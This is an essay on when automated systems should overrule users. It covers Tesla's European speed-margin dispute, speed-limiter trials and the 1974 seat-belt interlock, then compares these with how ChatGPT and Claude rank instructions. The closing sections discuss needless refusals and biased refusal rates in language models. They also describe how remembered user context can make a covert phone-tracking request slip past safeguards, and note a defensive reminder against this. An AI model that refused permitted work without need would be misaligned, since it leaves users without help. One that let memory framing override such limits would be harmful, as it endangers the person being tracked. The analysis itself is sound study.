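Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives on motorway-type roads and the driver may stop watching the road until prompted to take over. The system must obey local traffic rules, so it cannot offer a setting that exceeds the speed limit. The regulation also caps the system's speed, originally at 60 km/h and, since later amendments, at 130 km/h.

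Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed together but legally only assist a human driver. FSD falls under this regulation but doesn't fully comply with it. *Article 39*, Tesla's published safety case for Europe, lists five exemptions the company requested. One would let the system itself raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

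Traficom likewise lists this contextual speed setting as a departure from current law, but compares a margin set by the driver with ordinary cruise control. Regulation 171 therefore seems to let the driver set a speed above the detected limit, but not let the system choose one for her. If so, an American-style profile would probably also need an exemption, because the driver who picks it never sets a speed.

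Regulation 157 requires the system to obey the speed limit because the system might be the only one watching the road. Regulation 171 differs because a human is, at least formally, also watching and can be held responsible for the speed.

### The European dispute of 2026

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on April 10, 2026, after testing it for more than a year and a half. It used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows new technology that doesn't fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. RDW stressed that the driver remains responsible and that the European software is not comparable with the American version. Evidence about Mad Max therefore doesn't directly apply to the European version, and Tesla doesn't offer the profile in Europe.

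The European version could still exceed the speed limit in two ways. With Speed Offset, the driver could set a margin of up to 50 percent above the detected limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusted the maximum to the flow of traffic. Traficom explained that the offset was a maximum rather than a target, so the car still adapted to the situation. On Finnish motorways, the car could not exceed 120 km/h. Tesla had thus built a hard limit for motorways, where pedestrians are rarest, but kept the margin on roads where people walk.

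Opposition began within weeks, when the Swedish Transport Administration, the country's roads authority, wrote on April 30 to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where EU member states vote on such approvals. It recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits, according to a Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* (2026). A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, represents Sweden on the committee and was still working out its position in June.

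Other governments accepted the risk. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority gave the same reason.

As a compromise, Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed EU approval on October 6 after agreeing with Tesla that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 percent, Reuters reported in CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech*. The ministry also wanted drivers to remain "100 percent" responsible, according to inSüdthüringen's *«Assisted Driving»: Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um*. France still objected to speeding in towns, Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, and it refuses to authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas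 wish*.

Tesla then asked RDW to approve a smaller margin for every country using the Dutch approval. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW confirmed on November 3 that it had agreed to cut the maximum from 50 percent to 10. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, and Tesla now switches off some other speed functions by default. RDW didn't specify which ones, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

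A further update made speeding more deliberate. The driver must now scroll a control upwards to confirm a maximum above the displayed value, and the on-screen speed-limit sign pulses red while the car exceeds it, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Both UA.News reports relay the news site Electrek, so the details are second-hand.

These changes strengthen the case for holding the driver responsible. Under the old design she could set 50 percent once and forget about it, but now she has to ask for the margin on every trip, see a number and confirm it. The share of trips on which drivers restore the margin also shows the designer roughly how much they want it.

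The committee had not voted by December 4, 2026. It met in June and October without voting, and its next meeting was postponed to December 15, a European Commission spokesperson told Reuters (*EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, The Star, 2026). The draft agenda listed a "possible vote" for the first time, and Tessier (2026), in *Tesla FSD : l’Europe pourrait voter le 15 décembre*, also described the vote only as a possibility. However, a Commission letter described by Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, indicates that everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary.

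Approval needs 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France and Sweden together have less than a fifth of the population, so they can't block it alone. By early December, twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval nationally. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions lapse after six months.

If the Commission authorises the exemption, it must adapt the general rules to recognise the technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use it. The margin first allowed for one company could then become common in European cars.

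### How much difference a margin makes

Even a small percentage margin above the speed limit has a considerable effect on stopping. Suppose a car reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian stands just beyond the point where the car would stop if it were driving at the limit. The table gives the speed at which the car would hit her if it used its full margin.

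| Posted limit | Speed with 10% margin | Speed at impact | Speed with 50% margin | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 33 km/h | 16 km/h | 45 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 26 km/h | 75 km/h | 61 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 110 km/h | 48 km/h | 150 km/h | 117 km/h |

The impact speed is so high because a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres of braking. At 33 km/h, the car also travels further before the brakes take effect and then has more energy to lose. This example is a worst case, since most pedestrians who step out are either nearer or further away. But it shows why driving 10% faster can turn a near miss into a collision.

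In return, the user saves 11 seconds per kilometre where the limit is 30 km/h and about 3 seconds where it is 100 km/h, if nothing else delays her. In towns, traffic lights and queues will cancel much of that saving.

By Nilsson's rule of thumb, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed, so if all traffic sped up by 10 percent, they would rise by about 46 percent (1.1⁴ is 1.46). One brand's cars won't raise average speeds nearly that much, and a car that uses its margin only occasionally adds less than one that always does. The cut from 50 percent to 10 was still a large improvement, because if all traffic sped up by 50 percent, there would be about five times as many fatal crashes (1.5⁴ is about 5).

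### No margin, a small margin or the driver's choice

The best argument for no margin is that a manufacturer that offers one makes speeding easier on every road where its cars drive. Traficom expects many Finns to use the margin because speeding is already very common in Finland. In the Swedish letter, the Transport Administration warned against letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits", because this would undermine both the law and the expected safety benefit. A ban would be only a small burden on the driver, since she could still press the accelerator when she had a reason to.

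Defenders of a small margin over the speed limit say it helps traffic flow. TechRadar's *Germany could force Tesla to ditch its misleading ‘Full Self Driving’ name* quotes Germany's ministry as arguing that "minor speeding can contribute to a more even and fluid traffic". A small margin might also prevent some of the risky overtaking that slower cars provoke, while adding modestly to stopping distance, and 10 percent is less than many human drivers allow themselves.

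Tesla provides the most specific evidence for this view. It took 708 random samples from its European test fleet where the software had raised the maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit and another vehicle was nearby. After excluding slow traffic, 680 remained. Tesla reports that the car drove faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles in only 12 of these, and never faster than the fastest one.

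This shows that the car rarely led the speeding, but not that the speeding was safe, because the study includes no crash counts and no comparison with the same car kept at the limit. The result may also partly reflect the traffic, since a car can't drive faster than the one ahead of it for long, and samples with a vehicle just ahead would tend to give this result whatever the software did. Every sample also included other traffic, but a driver can set the same margin on an empty street beside a school, where there is no flow to match.

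The flow argument therefore supports a margin only on busy roads without pedestrians, if it supports one at all. Tesla's other reason, that the car sometimes misreads the limit, doesn't justify a 10 percent margin either, because that is too small to correct most misreadings.

Some people argue that the driver should decide whether a supervised system may exceed the speed limit. They point out, fairly, that an ordinary car will exceed any limit if its driver presses the pedal, and that the law has always relied on drivers not to. The driver also holds the licence and pays the fine, and she may have information the car lacks, such as that a sign is out of date. On this view, a supervised system is another control for the driver to use, so it's odd to forbid it from doing what she can already do with the pedal.

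But a driver has to keep pressing the pedal to speed, whereas a setting keeps the car speeding while she thinks about something else. Her choice also endangers other people, and being willing to pay a fine doesn't entitle her to do that. Anyone who takes the driver's choice seriously should object just as strongly to the removal of Max Speed in the United States, because it took away the choice to obey the limit.

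On present evidence, the best policy is to allow no margin above the speed limit wherever people walk or cycle. A small margin on motorways is harder to rule out, because the extra risk falls mostly on people in cars and traffic there may flow better, but a company that wants one should first compare crashes with and without it. Until then, a designer can meet most reasonable complaints by letting the driver correct a misread sign and exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator when she needs to, provided that the car returns to the limit as soon as she lifts her foot.

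## What it costs to overrule users, and how to reduce the cost

If a car automatically keeps to the speed limit, its driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, but she can also switch it off for good. That removes its protection for her and for anyone crossing the road in front of her. So even when other people's safety justifies overruling her, a designer has to consider how she will react.

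Overruling a user wastes her time and annoys her. If the system does so by mistake, perhaps because it misread a sign, she may also distrust it when it is right. Some users switch the system off, and others find a way to defeat it. If enough of them complain, legislators may intervene, as the US Congress did in 1974 over a device that made people wear seat belts.

Researchers have measured these reactions best for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which finds the speed limit from a digital map, a camera that reads signs, or both. Advisory ISA warns the driver when she exceeds the limit. Overridable ISA, often called voluntary, keeps the car within the limit unless she overrides it. Mandatory ISA doesn't let her override it, except perhaps in an emergency.

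### Who switches it off

Jamson (2006), in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, tested an overridable version of ISA with ten drivers in a simulator and eight on a 70-kilometre route of real roads. Everyone drove once without ISA, then came back for two or three drives with it. ISA was on at the start of each of these drives, and drivers could turn it off and on with buttons on the steering wheel.

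The drivers on real roads kept ISA on about 60 percent of the time. Most of the rest of the time, they weren't speeding anyway. The exception was a rural 30 mph zone just after a 60 mph stretch, where drivers felt pressure from the traffic behind and used ISA only 30 percent of the time. They spent about 38 percent of their time there at least 10 percent over the limit, whether or not they had ISA. On urban roads with the same limit, that share fell from 18 percent to 13 percent with ISA.

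Drivers who sped more used ISA less on the road, with a correlation of −0.43, but in the simulator the correlation was close to zero. Jamson concluded from the road result that the people who would benefit most choose not to use ISA. Eight drivers are weak evidence for this. A correlation of −0.43 among eight people would not normally be statistically significant, so the test presumably counted several observations per person.

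*ISA-UK intelligent speed adaptation* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) reports a much larger trial that supports the same conclusion. In it, 79 drivers in and around Leeds and Leicestershire each borrowed a modified Skoda for six months, with ISA active for the middle four. Drivers could override ISA by pressing a red button or pushing the accelerator to the floor, and it came back on automatically once their speed fell below the limit. The cars covered 570,660 kilometres in total.

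Speeding fell significantly on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph. *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver* (Lai and Carsten, 2012), a paper on the same trials, reports that the usual bell-shaped spread of speeds became lopsided, with many more cars bunched near the limit. Drivers went back to speeding in the final month, when the researchers had turned ISA off.

Drivers overrode ISA most on 70 mph roads and next most on 20 and 30 mph roads, where they are most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists. Men overrode it more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones. But even though drivers could override ISA, every group sped less with it than without it, including the groups that overrode it most.

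The trial also recorded some drawbacks. Satisfaction with ISA dipped after the first month, then rose steadily. Drivers felt at greater risk when overtaking or in fast traffic. On observed drives in one of the four trials, they went through more amber lights with ISA on, perhaps to make up lost time. The counts were small, but measuring only speed would miss such a side effect.

### Warning, limiting or forcing

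Stricter versions of intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) are expected to improve safety more, but people also resist them more. In a web survey reported in *Acceptability of ISA* (Vlassenroot, Brookhuis and colleagues, 2010), 95 percent of respondents favoured ISA, but seven in ten wanted it only to inform or warn them. People would choose a more restrictive version only if enough other cars had it too.

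| Version | Estimated fall in injury accidents if every British car had it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | No comparable estimate | Relies on the driver's willingness to slow down |
| Overridable | 12% | Drivers who speed override it most |
| Mandatory | 29% | Frustration, and riskier driving in other ways |

RoadSafe, a British road-safety partnership, published both estimates, which come from models rather than crash counts. The figure for mandatory ISA matches the World Highways figure for full compliance with speed limits, so it seems to assume that nobody defeats the device. On the same calculation, full compliance would also prevent about half of fatal crashes.

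Comte (2001) found signs that mandatory ISA could lose some of this benefit. Drivers reported more frustration and felt they were losing time. In a simulator, they accepted smaller gaps in traffic and followed other cars less safely. They preferred a version they could override, especially those who described themselves as speeders.

### Strictness against use

Suppose a strict limiter prevents 80 percent of violations when it is on, but drivers use it on half of their trips. A milder one prevents 50 percent, and drivers use it on 90 percent of trips. If violations are spread evenly across trips, the strict limiter prevents 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent of them, and the mild one prevents 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent. The strict limiter would prevent more violations only if drivers used it on more than about 56 percent of trips.

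The British trials suggest that people who speed are more likely to turn ISA off, so violations are more common on trips without it. Suppose the 50 percent of trips without the strict limiter account for 70 percent of all violations, and the 10 percent of trips without the mild limiter account for 20 percent.

| Situation | Strict limiter prevents | Mild limiter prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Violations spread evenly | 40% | 45% |
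| Speeders switch it off more | 24% | 40% |
| Nobody can switch it off | 80% | 50% |

The ranking reverses in the last row, so a designer who sells to the public should worry about whether people will keep the device on at least as much as about how strict it is. An employer or a court can require people to keep it on, and so can choose the strict version.

### Europe's requirement for new cars

All newly registered vehicles in the European Union have needed intelligent speed assistance (ISA) since July 2024, according to the FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026). Britain has not adopted the rule, but most new cars there have the same software. Drivers can turn ISA off. For example, Hyundai drivers can do so each time they start the car.

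Estimates of how many drivers switch off speed assistance vary widely. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners in January 2025 and found that 46 percent of people with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time. Most of those who did said they didn't need it. In March 2025 the road-safety charity Brake surveyed 2,016 drivers, and only 10.9 percent said they had switched it off. The gap may be because Brake also counted drivers whose cars don't have it. Neither survey recorded speeds, so we can't tell from them how much protection the system still provides.

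Part of the problem is that the systems sometimes get the speed limit wrong. One driver told Which? that her car had displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Cameras can pick up signs meant for a parallel road, and participants in the earlier British trials complained about errors in the maps.

ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59 percent of more than 500 lorry drivers surveyed in Germany did not use their assistance systems continuously. According to Trans.info, about 56 percent did not use lane keeping regularly, compared with 16 percent for speed assistance and 5 percent for emergency braking. Emergency braking overrules the driver more forcefully than the other systems but does so rarely, so how often a system interferes may matter more than how strongly it does.

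People are more willing to use a system that does what they ask. With adaptive cruise control, the driver chooses the speed, and in FIA's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), 69 percent of drivers used it frequently or always, while 12.8 percent switched it off.

### Fleets and repeat speeders

New York City has tested a speed limiter that its employees cannot switch off. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 city vehicles and school buses that had the device with 270 similar ones that didn't, over 60 days before and after activation. The device stopped a vehicle from accelerating once it was 11 mph over the speed limit, but the driver could lift the restriction for 15 seconds by pressing a dashboard button.

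The researchers counted only the time when traffic gave drivers an opportunity to speed. In vehicles with the device, the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell 64 percent, from 3.17 to 1.14 percent. In the comparison group, it rose from 3.13 to 3.43 percent. The city has since required the device on eligible vehicles, according to Government Fleet.

The city chose the 11 mph margin, later 10, partly to help drivers accept the device, but this limited the benefit. Speeding by smaller amounts did not change. In a separate group of 130 vehicles with a history of speeding, it rose slightly, while severe speeding fell by 49 percent. The results for that group cover only 30 days before and 30 days after, with no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

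US states are now requiring speed limiters for the drivers least likely to choose them. Since July 1, 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order one for drivers convicted of reckless driving or excessive speeding (Boleman, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*, 2026). At a demonstration reported in WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders*, the driver floored the accelerator, an alarm sounded and the car stayed at 25 mph. Drivers pay for the device themselves. Anyone who tampers with it risks up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025).

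New York State's new law applies to vehicles with 16 or more speed-camera violations in a year. The campaign group Families for Safe Streets (2026) expects it to affect about 10,000 drivers a year. From January 2029, Washington State will let some suspended drivers choose between not driving and driving with a limiter, according to Axios' *Speed-limiting tech coming for high-risk drivers in Washington* (2025).

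The argument for these laws depends on how well driving bans work. Fortune reports that Mari Leavitt, who sponsored Washington's bill, cited studies in which around three-quarters of people who lose their licence drive anyway. A limiter that people keep using could therefore protect more pedestrians than a ban they ignore. But a driver can still borrow a car that has no limiter, and Virginia's programme is too new for its effect on crashes to be known.

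### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s only 11 to 14 percent of Americans wore seat belts, according to figures quoted by Marist Poll. NHTSA responded by requiring 1974 models without airbags or other automatic protection to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that people had to fasten the belt after sitting down, so they could not bypass the interlock by leaving the belt buckled.

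The interlock did make more people wear belts. In March 1974 NHTSA estimated proper belt use in the new models at 60 percent at most, which was far above the national rate. The agency expected the figure to fall as more owners learned to disable the system.

Many owners already had good reason to defeat the seat belt interlock. In some cars, the system registered groceries or luggage on the passenger seat as an unbelted person and prevented the car from starting, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The bypass button meant for such faults sometimes failed too. Owners of some cars could defeat the interlock by unplugging it. Carmakers had received only about six months' notice, and the National Academies found that NHTSA had introduced the system without extensive study or pilot testing.

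In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring seat-belt interlocks and let owners remove them. It also limited a much milder measure, the audible belt reminder, to eight seconds, and did not relax that limit until 2012. A later NHTSA survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, found overall belt use of about 20 percent. The agency credited interlocks for higher use in the 1974 and 1975 models, although many owners had disconnected them.

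This history shows that a badly tested device can discredit gentler ones. It does not prove that people will reject every device that forces them to be safe, because the faults, the haste and the principle of being forced all angered drivers at once, and nobody can now separate their effects. Most Americans also didn't wear belts, so the interlock overruled the majority on every trip. New York started with 50 vehicles and expanded to 500, which gives a designer a chance to find faults like the groceries problem before the public does.

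Defeating a speed limiter endangers other people, whereas unplugging an interlock mainly endangered the owner, so the designer has a better reason to make the limiter hard to defeat and the state has a better reason to punish tampering. The limiter may not be more popular as a result, because drivers notice the delay on every trip but pedestrians never learn that it kept them from being hit. Still, 56 percent of participants in the trial by Carsten and colleagues approved of compulsory ISA for all drivers, and most of the 1,802 US drivers in an IIHS survey supported anti-speeding technology in cars (*Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows*, Claims Journal, 2024).

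### Making a refusal easier to accept

**The system can explain why it refuses.** A car that won't go faster can show the speed limit it has detected, which also lets the driver spot a misread sign. The evidence that explanations help is indirect. Carsten and colleagues cite a Dutch trial in which a short information campaign raised positive attitudes to ISA from 55 to 80 percent, but this measured opinions about ISA in general. In a survey reported by Auto Express, 40 percent of drivers said they got too little information about assistance systems when buying a car, so there is room to improve. Neither study tested whether an explanation at the moment of refusal keeps people from switching the system off.

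A system should give way to its user when no safety rule is involved, because overruling the user's tastes can also lose users. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.6 review* (2026) describes a drive on which the reviewer, who had used the software every day for 59 days, signalled left three times to leave a lane that was about to end. Each time, the car cancelled the signal and stayed in the lane. He took over and drove the rest of the way home. Either lane would have been lawful, and he admitted that the car's choice might have saved time, but he considered merging late inconsiderate. He was delighted, however, when the car used his preferred entrance to a shop. This is one enthusiast's account, and no trial has measured whether satisfying such tastes makes people more patient with a safety rule.

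Designers should keep delays short. If a full stop takes three seconds and an overcautious car then waits another five at a clear junction, most of the driver's irritation comes from a wait that adds no safety. The designer can remove those five seconds without changing the rule. After months with ISA, the British drivers were less likely to believe that speeding would get them there sooner, though they also reported more time pressure on the observed drives. The trials did not vary the length of the delay, so they can't show how much difference a few seconds make. A margin above the speed limit, like New York's or the one Tesla negotiated in Europe, also reduces annoyance, but it partly relaxes the rule.

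**Letting the user take over, visibly and briefly,** is the measure with the best support, because Comte's drivers were more willing to accept ISA when they could override it. The override should end automatically. During the first four months of New York's 50-car pilot, drivers used the button hundreds of times, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). Even 999 uses of 15 seconds each would total just over four hours across all 50 cars. With a switch that turns the limiter off for a whole trip, the cars could spend more time than that without it in one day.

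When a driver overrides ISA, the car should also make clear that she is responsible. In the British trial, it made a sound and changed the speed-limit display at each override. Recording each override would help an employer or investigator, but we don't know whether it would make drivers more careful. In the same trial, fleet drivers overrode ISA less than private motorists in towns but more on 70 mph roads, so working for an organisation did not consistently restrain them.

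An override that lets the car speed suits a supervised car, but a passenger in a driverless taxi shouldn't have one. The operator can still explain why the car won't speed, avoid needless waiting and let the passenger choose the route.

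## Applying the same choice to language assistants

A language assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also adapts to what its users like, and some of what they ask for would hurt other people. The company that trains it has to decide which requests it should follow and which rules no request can change. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each published a long document with their answer. Both companies have to rank more parties than a carmaker does, because businesses often build products on their models and give the models instructions before any user does. OpenAI calls these businesses developers, and Anthropic calls them operators.

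### Who can change which instructions

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values behind it. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. These values often conflict, so the model also needs a ranking of instructions. The October 2025 edition set one out (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two editions and finds the ranking essentially unchanged.

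The Spec ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most of them are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank second, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines rank lowest, and even an implicit request can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. When two levels conflict, the higher one takes precedence, as in the strict ranking described for planners.

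OpenAI illustrates the ranking with two requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow the safety rule. If she asks the model to "roast" her, meaning to insult only her, for fun, it should generally follow her wish over a lower-level policy against abuse.

In the new edition, OpenAI weakened a protection for third parties. The principle that the model should control the side effects of its actions moved from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports that consulting an AI model turned up no practical difference. Root rules still cover dangerous or illegal side effects, but whether the model avoids smaller harms to other people, such as a flood of automated emails, may now depend on what the user wants.

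Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic argues that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. It therefore reserves "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours, such as giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Operators can restrict or extend Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits operators set.

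| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A user can change | Guidelines and user-level defaults, unless the developer forbids it | Tone, bluntness and other defaults that the operator leaves open |
| A business customer can change | The same, plus developer-level defaults | Which defaults apply and how far users may adjust them |
| Neither can change | Root and system rules | Hard constraints and Anthropic's own limits |

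### Tracking a former partner's phone

Suppose a user has told her assistant to give blunt answers without warnings, and she then asks how to track her former partner's phone without his knowledge. Her preference for blunt answers concerns only how the assistant talks to her, but tracking the phone would put him at risk without his consent. Under the harm principle, her curiosity doesn't justify that risk.

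Under the Model Spec, the assistant should honour the user's preference for bluntness. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance in October because it thinks the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences. The tracking request conflicts with a root-level rule, which a developer can't override either. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that the model should never provide detailed instructions for violating personal privacy, and Mowshowitz reports that the new edition puts more emphasis on private information in explaining the purpose of root rules.

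Claude should reach the same answer by using judgment. Tracking an adult's phone isn't on its short list of hard constraints, so Claude has to weigh how likely and serious the harm is, and whether the person affected has consented. Here he hasn't, and secret tracking can help someone find and attack him. Judgment could in principle lead to a different answer in an unusual case, which is both the advantage and the danger of relying on it.

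Both assistants can refuse in one sentence and offer a lawful alternative, such as asking him to share his location. A lecture on stalking would ignore her "no warnings" instruction without protecting him any further. But that instruction is general, and she may have given it while asking about recipes, so it is weak evidence of what she wants when she is in danger herself.

| Request | Who is at risk | A suitable blunt answer |
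|---|---|---|
| Find her own lost phone | Nobody | The steps |
| Find out whether he is tracking her phone | The user | The steps, and a warning that removing a tracker may alert him |
| Track his phone secretly | The former partner | A short refusal and a lawful alternative |
| Track his phone, because "he agreed" | The former partner, if this is untrue | How he can switch on location sharing from his own phone |

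The assistant can't check the claim that he agreed, so the last answer gives instructions that work if he did and are of little use to her otherwise. A company that sells a family-location app could tell the assistant to discuss only location sharing, but it couldn't authorise it to help hide the app on another adult's phone.

### Two earlier ways to separate help from harm

Companies have commonly trained assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which applies preference learning to pairs of answers and then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often. A single choice between two answers can't show that clear instructions for tracking someone are both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

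Dai and colleagues therefore asked people about the two qualities separately, in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They fitted a reward model *r* to the judgments of helpfulness and a cost model *c* to the judgments of harm. Training then looks for

the highest average of *r*, minus a penalty for straying from the original model, provided that the average of *c* is at most *τ*.

They put a small model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this. Before the second and third rounds, testers tried to provoke harmful answers, which went into the new training data.

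This is a cap on an average, so it has the same weakness as such caps in cars. Suppose *τ* is zero, 99 harmless answers have a cost of −1 each, and one dangerous answer has a cost of 50. The average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit. The method also does not guarantee that a trained model will stay under the cap. Chittepu and colleagues point this out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) and add a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another variant that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the one dangerous answer in a hundred more directly. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model is writing.

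In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI instead broke a written policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "it refuses" or "it judges the user". A language model classified each statement as true or false, and the researchers added a weighted sum of the results to the helpfulness score. When the policy changed, engineers could rewrite the statements without collecting a new set of human judgments.

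Suppose a helpfulness model gives tracking instructions a score of 6 and any refusal a 1 (the numbers are invented). The rules subtract 8 for enabling secret tracking and 2 for lecturing. The short refusal ends with 1, the refusal with a lecture with −1 and the instructions with −2, which is the right order. But the penalty is soft, so a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh it. If the model gave the instructions 10, they would end with 2 and rank first.

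Companies now rely more on the model's understanding of written principles. According to Fortune (2026), Claude critiques and revises its own answers against the constitution during training, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic also uses the document to create synthetic training data. In late 2024, OpenAI announced deliberative alignment, which teaches reasoning models the text of its safety policies so they can consult it before answering. The company concedes that its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. These companies may still use separate harm scores somewhere in training, but the ranking now depends heavily on whether the model has understood it.

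### When memory changes the refusal

Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, which makes them more useful and gives users another way to change the assistants' behaviour. In a 2024 paper on personalised language models, Kirk and colleagues list invasion of privacy and exploitation of vulnerable people among the risks, and ask who should set the bounds. An earlier version of the paper proposed three layers of limits, set first by governments, then by companies, then by users. OpenAI's ranking resembles the company and user layers, but OpenAI writes the top level itself.

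Under the Model Spec, personalisation in ChatGPT should never override anything above the guideline level, so a remembered preference for bluntness can change only the tone. But a memory can also change how the model interprets a request, so that no rule appears to be in conflict. For example, if the assistant remembers that its user is heartbroken and can't sleep, it may interpret her question about her former partner's phone as a plea for reassurance.

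*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) investigates this weakness. Its tests measure how often harmful requests succeed across eight categories, including self-harm, abuse and privacy. It proposes generating a reminder of two to four sentences, addressed to the model, that memories of a user's emotions or circumstances can make a harmful request seem appropriate. The model must then refuse clearly before it offers anything else. Such a reminder could also make the model too cautious. For example, a memory that a former partner has threatened the user is a good reason to help her check her own phone for trackers.

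A memory can also make refusals unfair. Suppose that one in ten people who ask how to locate a phone want to track someone secretly, and that 40 percent of them have mentioned a recent break-up, compared with 10 percent of the others. Among people who have mentioned a break-up, the share who want to track someone secretly is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or 31 percent. The memory is a reason for caution, but the other 69 percent have done nothing wrong.

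Some differences in how a model treats users have no such justification. Li, Chen and Saphra found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 refused requests for forbidden information more often when the user's biography described someone young, female or Asian-American. The football team the user supported also affected its refusals. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the result is useful for deciding what to test in today's assistants but doesn't show how they behave.

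OpenAI's new rules on memory also protect people outside the conversation. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which ChatGPT writes a birthday invitation for a user's friend who has recently stopped drinking. It suggests ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety. Another user has asked ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. When she wants a chocolate cake, it asks once and then places the order if she confirms, since only her own resolution is at stake and she can waive it.

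### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A designer can define "stop" by a speed, a place and a duration, but there is no such test for "Don't help people violate someone's privacy." The law professor Yuval Shany observes that many parts of Anthropic's constitution are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules, though he credits it with concrete examples and a ranking of priorities (Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether an answer broke a rule, which makes a final check like those used in cars much harder to build.

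An assistant also has less information about the third party than a car does. A car may fail to detect a pedestrian, but its cameras are pointed at where she would be. An assistant has only the user's account of the former partner, and a user planning to harm him has a strong motive to describe him falsely or leave him out.

Intent also matters more for language assistants than for driving systems. A rolling stop is equally dangerous whatever the driver's intent, but the same explanation of how phone trackers work can help one reader avoid being tracked and help another track someone. An assistant has to choose an answer for everyone who might plausibly send the same words, much as the designer of a fleet chooses how its cars behave at every junction.

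Needless refusals are harder to count than needless stops. A recording can show that a junction was empty and that the stop lasted about three seconds. A transcript of a refusal doesn't show who was asking, or whether they quickly found the answer elsewhere or gave up. The refusal may do no harm, or it may mean that a woman whose former partner is tracking her never finds the device. Refusing is also not always a safe fallback. In 2025, OpenAI told its model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict, which is usually safe in a conversation but could fail someone who needs urgent help.

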